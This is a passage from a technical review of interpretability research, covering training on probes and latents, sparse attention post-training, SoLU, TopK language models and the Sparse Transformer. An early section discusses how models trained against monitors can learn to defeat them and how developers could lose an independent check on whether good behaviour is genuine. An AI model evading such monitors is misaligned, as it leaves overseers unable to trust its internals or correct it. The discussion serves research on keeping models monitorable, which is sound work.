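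The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text, which reduced false claims in what the model wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so much of the gain did not require training. Nine of ten benchmark scores changed by at most one point, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The reward probes selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. Prasad and colleagues checked this with only one seed and say that further training might change it.

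In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use latents to find unwanted differences between preferred and rejected responses before training on them. They can then replace the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s_u$, where $s_u$ is a latent's or probe's score for an unwanted concept. To test this correction, they added traits such as overconfidence to 5% of a model's training prompts, and the correction substantially reduced the traits. They judged success from the model's responses, which is more convincing than a better score from the tool that guided the training.

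Critics in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, argue that training on an interpretability tool will eventually ruin it. In some studies, models trained against monitors have learned to defeat them. One participant adds that choosing what to learn from a labelled gradient works only if the labels are correct and complete. This is a serious problem for SAEs, which have reconstruction errors and imprecise labels.

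A related worry is that developers will lose an independent test of whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. The model's internals can provide evidence of this if nobody trains on them. Goodfire proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Training would use tools that need few resources, such as SAEs, and testing would use tools that are slower and need more. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes still worked after training against non-linear ones. This is only a partial test of the proposal, because both kinds of probe targeted the same property and were fitted to the same kind of data.

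In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) answers that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as an independent test. Commenters reply that the burden of proof should be on those who want to use such methods, because companies may adopt a technique that appears to work and not keep a separate detector to check it.

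Nanda was more concerned about probes that are updated during training than about frozen ones. He expected updating to make training more effective but also to produce models that no probe could read. The 2026 experiments on harmfulness and honesty support his expectation that updating makes training more effective. They have not so far shown that it makes models unreadable to probes, although the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

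## Making a trained model's attention sparse

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) penalises the number of connections through which a trained language model passes information between tokens. These connections can be counted directly, so the training doesn't rely on the score of a learned tool such as an SAE or a probe. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method cut the connections to less than half a percent of their original number with only a small rise in loss.

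### Attention and the size of circuits

An MLP processes each token separately. Anything one token needs from another has to come through attention, the step in which each token reads from itself and earlier tokens. Every layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. A head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. Token $i$ then receives

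$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_{j'}/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The better token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the more of token $j$'s value it reads.

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so every token attends at least slightly to every earlier one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. On a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 such connections, or about 300,000 in the whole model. Someone looking for a circuit (a subset of units and connections that suffices for a given behaviour) can't simply ignore the weak connections, because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

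Draye and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small models trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary model spreads information about each digit over all the positions. The model trained with a penalty on connections computes each digit of the answer by first reading the two digits above it, then reading the carry in the next layer only when there is one.

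### Gates on the connections

To apply this to a finished model, the researchers add a gate to every connection. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (shut), and it opens with probability $s(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)$, where $s$ is the same function that turns a probe's result into a probability. A match of 4 opens the gate 98% of the time and a match of −4 only 2% of the time. Token $i$ now receives

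$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j .$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first gate is open, the token receives only half of the first value. The remaining weight is not rescaled to 1, so a head can contribute nothing by closing all its gates. An ordinary head's weights must sum to 1, and GPT-2's later layers put much of that weight on a marker at the start of the text. In the sparse version, attention to that marker falls to almost zero by the middle layers.

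A token behind a shut gate can still reduce the weight of one behind an open gate, because the head calculates the weights over all the tokens before it applies the gates. The count of connections doesn't include this influence.

The sparsity penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of the gates' opening probabilities. Training can lower this sum smoothly even though each gate is either open or shut. Since the rest of the layer is unchanged, the original weights can be loaded directly. The random gates disturb the model at first, but it recovers within a small number of training steps.

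### Letting the loss set the penalty

Lai and Heimersheim chose the strength of their extra loss terms by hand. Draye and colleagues instead choose the highest loss they will accept, $\tau$, and minimise the expected number of connections $C$ subject to that limit. In practice, they solve

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\big[\,C + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - \tau)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to lower the bracket and adjusting $\lambda$ to raise it. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the prediction loss, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more pressure to remove connections.

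Suppose $\lambda$ is 1,000. Removing one connection then lowers the bracket as long as it adds less than 0.001 nats to the loss. While the loss is below $\tau$, the term in parentheses is negative and $\lambda$ falls. At a $\lambda$ of 500, removing a connection can add up to 0.002 nats and still lower the bracket. If the loss rises above $\tau$, $\lambda$ grows and training prioritizes prediction again. The pressure to remove connections therefore increases until the loss reaches $\tau$. When the loss of the largest model jumped about a quarter of the way through training, this pressure eased automatically until the model had recovered.

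The researchers also added the KL divergence between the original and sparse models to the training loss and found that this made training more stable. They set no separate limit on this term.

### Loss and benchmark results

The two main experiments used GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights on texts of 64 tokens, which took a week on one graphics processor. They trained OLMo using low-rank adapters of rank 400 on texts of 512 tokens, which took two weeks.

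| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

If these shares are fractions of the connections that attention allows, a GPT-2 head keeps four or five connections on a 64-token text, so most tokens receive no information through a given head. An OLMo head keeps slightly more than one connection per token.

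Both target losses are a little higher than the original models' losses, although the paper's summary says that the models retain their original loss. The typical probability of the correct token falls from 3.1% to 3.0% in GPT-2 and from 10.6% to 10.2% in OLMo. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks.

Sparsity may have raised GPT-2's loss by more than 0.02 nats. Draye and colleagues trained the model further on OpenWebText, a public imitation of its original training data. An ordinary copy given the same training would be a fairer baseline, and its loss would probably be below 3.48. The researchers did compare equally trained models in a smaller experiment, using ordinary and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained on the same 5 billion tokens, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections. It found a fact hidden in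 a long text 91.9% of the time, against 91.8% for the ordinary version, and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, against 92.5%. But looking up one item should need few connections. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention still require proper study.

### How much smaller the circuits became

The researchers find circuits with activation patching. They take a prompt that the model answers correctly and a similar one that changes the answer. In one task, the model completes "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year, and the altered prompt starts from 1301. They copy each component's activation, one at a time, from the altered run into the correct run, and score the component's importance by how much the model's preference for the right answer falls. They then keep only the highest-scoring components,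 fix the rest at zero or at their average, and count how many are needed to preserve 90% of the preference.

To copy a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before sparse training and 9 afterwards. In most of the 9, each token attends to a single position a fixed distance back, as one would expect of a head that copies a sequence. GPT-2's other tasks were choosing a later year and naming the person who receives an object ("Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to"). OLMo's tasks were longer versions of the naming task and completing a program's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

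The reduction in circuit connections is partly to be expected, because the sparse models have far fewer connections overall, about 450 times fewer in GPT-2 and 230 times fewer in OLMo. Even a circuit that shrank 97-fold takes up a larger share of its model's connections than before. The smaller circuit is still much easier to read, but the number of heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads.

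The search method may also make the original model's circuits look larger than they are. If two heads do the same job, both get low scores, and the search adds many other heads before it reaches them. Barez and colleagues note that behaviours often depend on several redundant pathways, and that methods which learn what to remove usually find sparser circuits than patching does. A better search might therefore shrink the original model's circuits more than the sparse model's. The sparse model would still have a practical advantage, because a simple search works well on it.

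For a more detailed comparison, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for each version of GPT-2 and traced how latents at one token influence latents at another. Each of these links can pass through many heads at once. Over ten prompts, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections to account for 90% of an average link. Computing all the links for one prompt took minutes instead of hours.

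In one example, the model reads 'The opposite of "large" is "' and predicts "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the influence from the latents for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. The five heads' keys respond to latents for size and opposition, and their queries respond to latents that are active inside quotation marks. Some of these labels are imprecise, since one latent in the "opposite" group responds mainly to the word "wider" in the examples given. The comparison may also be affected by the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found in cross-layer transcoders.

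### Equal loss and equal predictions

The constraint limits the average loss, but two models with the same average loss can make very different predictions. For example, if model A has losses of 0.1 and 1.9 nats on two tokens and model B has the reverse, both satisfy a limit of 1.0. But model A gives the first correct token a probability of 90% and the second 15%, while model B does the opposite.

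A KL target would distinguish the two models, because requiring equal predictions is stricter than requiring equal losses. If each token had only two possible values, the KL divergence between the models would average about 1.5 nats, even though their losses are equal.

The stricter target, a small KL divergence from the original model, penalises improvements as well as errors, so a limit on the loss may suit someone who only wants a usable model that is easier to study. If the goal is to explain the original model, the KL divergence must at least be small. Chen and colleagues used this target for their adapters.

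Draye and colleagues use both the loss and the KL divergence in training but report only the loss afterwards. The increases of 0.02 and 0.05 nats are averages, which could hide larger changes in both directions on individual tokens. The KL term makes this less likely, but how much less is unclear without its final value. Benchmark scores can hide differences too, since two models can each answer 70% of the questions correctly and fail on different ones. Even a KL divergence of zero would show only that the models' outputs match.

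### Redundant connections or a new mechanism

The result may mean that the original model had many connections it didn't need. The paper's summary suggests that much of the computation in attention is redundant, and Barez and colleagues, including Draye, say that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. If so, training removed unneeded connections, and the remaining circuits also describe the original model. The result may instead mean that training built a new, simpler mechanism for the same tasks. There was plenty of opportunity for this, since OLMo's adapters were trained on at least 3 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for theirs.

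An appendix compares GPT-2 before and after its attention was made sparse. On the name and year tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads are the same in both versions. The researchers also compared the connections that each sparse head keeps with an equal number of the strongest connections in the same head of the original. Only 5 to 10% match, against 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. They conclude that the method reorganises the model rather than simply pruning it, and they regard this reorganisation as the method's purpose.

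Both figures are hard to interpret. The overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads are compared, which the paper doesn't specify. Two random sets of 10 heads out of 144 would share about 7% of their heads, but two random sets of 60 would share 42%. The figure for connections may understate how much survived, because many of the strongest connections in the original lead to the marker at the start of the text, which the sparse model mostly stops attending to, and these may have carried little information. Even so, the appendix supports the second reading. The claim of redundancy can still hold in the weaker form that the task needs few connections, but this doesn't mean the original model was using those few.

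A more direct test would apply the sparse model's gates to the original weights. For each text, one would record which connections the sparse model keeps, replace all the others in the original with their average contributions, and measure the KL divergence without further training. The more the predictions changed, the more the original had relied on the removed connections, and almost no change would mean they were redundant. One could also remove the same head from both versions and check whether predictions get worse on the same prompts.

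The sparse training should also be repeated with different random seeds. If runs that start from the same original model settle on different connections, that would suggest that the training built new mechanisms. Agreement between runs would be harder to interpret, because the task might have only one simple solution, so the test should include a second original model trained separately. It also needs a copy of GPT-2 trained for just as long without the sparsity penalty. Further training alone may change which heads matter, and only that comparison would show how much of the change comes from sparsity.

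## Sparse activations: SoLU, TopK language models and the Sparse Transformer

Sparse attention reduces the number of connections between tokens but leaves the MLPs unchanged, and Draye and colleagues still needed transcoders to find interpretable units there. Another design lets only a few neurons respond strongly to each token. Each neuron may then come to represent a single feature, and researchers could interpret the neurons directly instead of fitting an SAE or a transcoder to them.

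Sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once, but not how many features share a neuron. For example, a neuron that responded to both Dutch text and chemical formulas would still be inactive on almost every token, because both are rare. Researchers have tested whether sparsity makes neurons more interpretable in three systems with increasingly strict sparsity rules: SoLU (2022), TopK language models (2025) and the Sparse Transformer (2026).

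### SoLU

An MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix to get one number per neuron, applies an activation function to these numbers, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. The usual function, GeLU, handles each neuron separately and is close to $x\cdot s(1.7x)$, with the same $s$ that turns a probe's result into a probability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced $s$ with a function of all the neurons in the layer:

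$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)} .$$

In SoLU, a large activation increases the softmax denominator for every neuron, which suppresses the small activations. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature stored on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread over all four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore tend to put important features on single neurons.

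To test this, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 text excerpts. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that difference is about one standard error, so it could be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank, but they suggest, among other possibilities, that neurons in larger models represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

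SoLU let the researchers interpret early MLP layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. Three neurons in these layers respond to the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, another neuron responds to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Neurons in such a model act directly on the prediction, so the researchers could check this label against the neuron's effect. The base64 neuron makes mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely.

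### How LayerNorm let hidden features through

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models were affected more. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss of performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list of numbers from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and usually then multiplies by learned scale factors. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats in most cases. Benchmark results were also similar overall, though the SoLU models were better at arithmetic and worse at the factual questions in TriviaQA. Training slowed by less than 1%.

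However, LayerNorm enlarges the activations that SoLU has shrunk. Suppose the inputs to SoLU are (1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0). No neuron stands out, and the information lies in the small differences between entries. SoLU gives about (0.36, 0.16, 0.25, 0.25), which looks like four barely active neurons. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of 0.255 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.071, giving about (1.5, −1.3, −0.1, −0.1). Without SoLU, LayerNorm would have given (1.4, −1.4, 0, 0), which is almost the same pattern.

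SoLU turns a single strong neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is seven times as long as the faint pattern. LayerNorm then turns this into (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), which has the same length as the restored faint pattern. The later layers therefore receive both patterns at equal strength, although researchers looking at the activations before LayerNorm would notice only the strong one.

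The faint pattern survives only when no neuron is strongly active. If the first entry were 5.2 instead of 1.2, the final list would be about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), with almost no trace of the difference between 0.8 and 1.0. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons matter when no aligned feature is present.

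The LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's denominator, because it removes any factor common to the whole list:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})) = \text{LN}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\exp(\mathbf{x})).$$

A network trained with $x\cdot\exp(x)$ would make the same predictions, and only the activations that researchers inspect would differ. Which tokens activate a neuron most strongly therefore depends partly on a division that has no effect on the rest of the network.

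To look for hidden features in a trained model, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result agrees with the arithmetic. Performance also fell when SoLU suppressed the spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them, which the team regards as circumstantial evidence that models rely on superposition.

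Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood more features than before, but they warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations might believe they had seen every feature. They later lost confidence in the interpretability measure, which relied on each neuron's strongest activations. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with a single meaning when strongly active also has a single meaning when weakly active, at least when the design favours strong activations that are easy to interpret. Anthropic's researchers eventually decided that sparse architectures were not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons, and turned to SAEs. Barez and colleagues think this shows that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, which is an argument for constraining the whole network, for instance by making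 its weights sparse.

### TopK language models

Setting weak activations to exactly zero closes the route that LayerNorm opened, since no rescaling can recover a pattern from zeros. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, apply this rule to the activation that each layer passes to the next. They keep the $k$ largest entries and zero the rest:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \ge \tau_k(\mathbf{x}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

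where $\tau_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the $k$-th largest entry and $f$ is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU. A TopK SAE uses the same rule for its latents, so the model's own activations now play the part of the latents. There is no reconstruction and therefore no loss gap. If a concept is missing, researchers also don't have to wonder whether the model lacks it or the SAE failed to find it.

In an ordinary residual stream, the individual entries have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the predictions. The TopK rule removes this freedom by selecting individual entries, which makes it at least plausible that features will line up with them.

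The models follow the Llama design, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and 1,024 or 2,048 entries per activation. The researchers trained them on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Each TopK layer keeps 64 entries, which is 6% of 1,024 or 3% of 2,048. The last two layers are ordinary layers without TopK.

Training starts dense and tightens gradually. During the first fifth of training, a factor $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, and the layer outputs

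$$\mathbf{y} = \alpha f(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{TopK}(\mathbf{x}).$$

An entry among the top 64 always keeps its full value. An entry of 0.5 outside the top 64 is unchanged at first, falls to 0.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.4, and ends at zero. Takahashi and colleagues found that this gradual reduction greatly helped training converge.

The table compares each TopK model with an ordinary model of the same width and depth. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 15 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of one in 15. The last column gives the difference in loss, in nats.

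| Width | Layers | TopK layers | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, TopK | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 6 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 14 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 22 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 6 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 14 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 22 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The drop in performance grows with the number of TopK layers and hardly depends on the width. At both widths, the 24-layer TopK model predicts worse than an ordinary model with 8 layers, so the sparse models benefit little from their additional depth. Extra width helps more. A 24-layer TopK model with 2,048 entries slightly outperforms an ordinary one with 1,024, but doubling the width at least doubles the size of every weight matrix that reads from the residual stream or writes to it.

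Making the last layers sparse raises the loss the most. In the 8-layer model with 1,024 entries, six TopK layers raise the loss by 0.09 nats, seven by 0.15 and all eight by 0.28. Keeping 512 of the 1,024 entries active instead of 64 removes only about a fifth of the increase. Much of the increase may therefore come from applying an activation function to the stream at all, which would delete its negative values, rather than from sparsity.

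The TopK models matched the ordinary models on some standard tests but not on others, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as "largely on par with the baseline". On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, the accuracy of the 24-layer models fell from 56 to 31% at the smaller width and from 64 to 33% at the larger one, not far above guessing. HellaSwag accuracy at the larger width fell from 37 to 28%, where guessing gives 25%. The TopK models kept up on Winogrande and OpenBookQA, but the ordinary models were already close to chance on both, so accuracy had little room to fall. The best result for TopK is on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Accuracy rose from 31.6 to 33.3% at the smaller width and fell from 38.8 to 35.1% at the larger.

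### What the TopK neurons respond to

To measure how specialised a neuron is, Takahashi and colleagues computed its average activation for each token in the vocabulary, turned these averages into proportions, and took their entropy. A neuron that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all 32,000 has an entropy of 10.4 in natural logarithms. In the ordinary 24-layer model, the average entropy is about 9.4 in the early layers, equivalent to an even response to about 12,000 tokens, and 8 to 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it stays between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, which are dense. An entropy of 6.5 is equivalent to an even response to about 670 tokens.

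The TopK neurons are clearly more selective for tokens, but this doesn't show that they represent concepts. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks were selective too, and that latents' spread over tokens grew with depth only in trained networks. The token entropy of the TopK models' neurons is low at every depth, so many of them may track particular words rather than ideas that different words can express.

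A companion measure, semantic entropy, was meant to address this. It takes the tokens that activate a neuron most, compares the vectors that represent them, and measures how widely the similarities are spread. The TopK models score between 3.0 and 3.7 and the ordinary ones about 4.3. But a low score only means that the similarities are close to one another, so a group of unrelated tokens, with all similarities near zero, would also score low. The comparison also uses the individual entries of an ordinary residual stream, which nobody expects to be interpretable. The paper claims interpretability comparable to that of SAEs, but it does not include an SAE trained on the ordinary model, which would be a fairer baseline.

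Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers chose selective neurons, labelled them by hand from their top tokens, and added a constant between 5 and 30 to one neuron at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Strengthening a "science" neuron produced a fairly coherent story about scientists. A "number" neuron produced a string of number words and colons, and a "work" neuron produced a passage about a power plant and engines that soon began to repeat itself. These neurons evidently push the output toward their labels. But the paper shows only one passage for each of four neurons, and doesn't measure how often steering succeeds or how much it reduces fluency.

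The TopK design is most useful for following a feature through training. SAEs trained on different checkpoints have different dictionaries, which researchers have to match up, but in a TopK model they can watch the same entry throughout. During the first thousand training steps, entry 894 responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly all of them. We would expect an entry to keep its meaning from layer to layer, since each layer adds to what it receives, but this would have been harder to see with an SAE.

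### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, all of whom also worked on the random baselines for SAEs, apply the TopK rule inside the MLP and leave the residual stream dense. Each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})).$$

Each neuron has a key, the row of $V_{\text{in}}$ that represents the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the column of $V_{\text{out}}$ that it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is a weighted sum of a few values, which is the structure that SAEs assume.

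The model has five layers and 256 entries per activation, and the researchers trained it on TinyStories, simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. They trained 35 versions with different MLP widths and numbers of active neurons. Their main version has 8,192 neurons per layer (32 for each entry of the activation), of which 8 are active on a token. Every 1,000 steps, they reset any neurons that had become almost permanently inactive.

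For the automated interpretability score, GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons from their strongest activations, then sorted 20 new passages for each neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The Sparse Transformer scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with about the same loss and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, so the gain comes from sparsity and not from the number of neurons.

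This is a large difference, but the test has two of the weaknesses already described. It did not use an untrained copy of the network as a control, although automated scores can also be high for random networks. The new passages also favoured strong activations, a practice that Anthropic's researchers came to distrust. The published examples show why weak activations should be checked too. One neuron in the fourth layer is labelled as responding to a colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful:". At half its maximum strength, it mostly responds to the "a" that introduces the surprising thing, and at a tenth, it responds to words such as "that", "in" and "it", with no obvious pattern. A neuron for the moral at the end of a story is more consistent, since even its weak activations fall on phrases like "she learned that".

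Removing neurons provides evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. When the researchers set all but eleven of the model's 41,000 neurons to zero, the model keeps 95% of that probability. When they set only those eleven to zero, the probability falls to a fifth of its original value. Forcing a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

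Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. The circuits leave out attention, which stays fully intact in these tests. Some also miss much of what the model relies on. For example, three neurons are enough to predict that a girl brushing her hair looked in the "mirror", but removing them leaves 90% of the probability, presumably because other neurons support the same answer. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits for the ordinary models, so it is unclear how much smaller the sparse model's circuits are.

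### The price in width

Across the 35 models, a simple formula fits the loss well, explaining 94% of its variance:

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per activation entry and $K$ the number active on each token. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1.0%. To go from 64 active neurons to 8 without any rise in loss, $M$ has to grow by a factor of $8^{0.015/0.038}$, or about 2.3. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a moderate increase in width can pay for strong sparsity.

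That exchange rate applies between two sparse models, and the comparison with an ordinary model is less favourable. The main Sparse Transformer has 32 neurons per activation entry, while an ordinary model with the same loss has 4, so full sparsity requires eight times the width. Activating only 8 neurons saves some of the extra computation, but the layer must still compute the input to all 8,192 to find the strongest. The researchers point out that mixture-of-experts models, which run only selected blocks of a network for each token, already expand their width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in computation. That technique has not been tested on the Sparse Transformer.

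The formula is also unsafe for predicting much larger models, because it comes from one dataset, one depth and one activation size, and has no minimum loss even though text is never fully predictable. Very wide models also have more dead neurons. With 64 neurons per entry and 8 active, 23% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main version.

### Testing SAEs and transcoders on known neurons

In the Sparse Transformer, researchers can check a learned dictionary against the neurons that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, like the layer itself. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. For each neuron's true vector, they found the learned vector with the highest cosine similarity, and averaged these similarities over all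 8,192 neurons.

A perfect dictionary would score 1. In 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24 against evenly spread targets because there are so many to choose from.

In the main run, the transcoder's output vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true values, 52.6% higher than the 0.465 for the SAE's dictionary directions. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also smaller, at 1% of the output's variance compared with 3.8% for the SAE. The table shows averages over three runs for several sparsity rules. Matryoshka is a variant in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also work on their own.

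| Sparsity rule | SAE, true values | Transcoder, true values | Transcoder, true keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 | 0.564 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 | 0.493 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 | 0.564 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 | 0.422 |

The SAE does surprisingly poorly, given that the outputs are sums of 8 vectors from a fixed list and its dictionary is exactly the right size to hold that list. But the 8,192 vectors share 256 dimensions, so an encoder that receives only their sum has to disentangle a lot of interference. The transcoder receives the layer's input, which determines which neurons activate. Korznikov and colleagues give the related explanation that having to reproduce the layer's behaviour rules out convenient but unfaithful solutions.

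The absolute similarities are too low to support so strong a claim. A similarity of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the keys are further off, at 0.564. A transcoder can thus reproduce 99% of a layer's output variance and still get the neurons considerably wrong, which is the danger of matching outputs by another mechanism. The average can also hide large differences between neurons. It would be 0.71 if half the neurons were recovered perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.42. In addition, one latent can count as the best match for several neurons.

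### How compression mixes meanings

In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer as a teacher and trained a dense MLP, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the teacher, and reproduced the outputs fairly well, with an error of 7.8% of the variance. To see which student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, they averaged each student neuron's activity over the tokens that activate that teacher neuron, and converted the averages into shares of the total. They then did the reverse for each student neuron.

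About 20 student neurons account for 80% of the activity associated with a typical teacher neuron, while a typical student neuron draws 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combines four unrelated functions: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons like this one, and in this case researchers can identify the components.

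The figure of 150 is probably too high. Eight teacher neurons are active on every token, and the averages attribute the student's response to all eight, even if only one caused it. Teacher neurons that are often active together also share more student neurons, but some of this overlap is automatic because their averages cover many of the same tokens. Switching off one teacher neuron at a time and retraining or refitting the student would show which responses each teacher neuron causes.

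The weights provide evidence less affected by this problem. The researchers compared each student neuron's vector with a weighted average of the teacher neurons' vectors. The typical similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Student neurons are therefore partly blends of teacher neurons, although a similarity of 0.60 leaves nearly two thirds of the squared length unexplained.

The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that this is how they arise in ordinary networks. An ordinary network has no sparse teacher, and it learns from text instead of copying a finished layer. The student is also a clear example of how a network can reproduce a layer's output using neurons with quite different functions.

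### From sparse networks to dense ones

If someone plans to use a sparse network, its neurons need only describe that network. Applying a result to a dense network requires more, and the recovery test depends on two properties that a dense network lacks. First, like a transcoder, the Sparse Transformer's MLP reads the input linearly, keeps the strongest units and adds up their vectors. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the transcoder still performed best in runs with 4 or 16 active latents and in runs with other sparsity rules, but those runs change only the details of the selection and keep the same general form. Second, the Sparse Transformer has a short list of active units for a tool to find, whereas hundreds of neurons may contribute to a token in an ordinary MLP.

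The test also uses the neurons as the correct answer. They are the layer's parts, but with a score of 0.866, some may have more than one meaning. If a transcoder split such a neuron into two latents with one meaning each, it would score lower on the test even though its description was arguably better.

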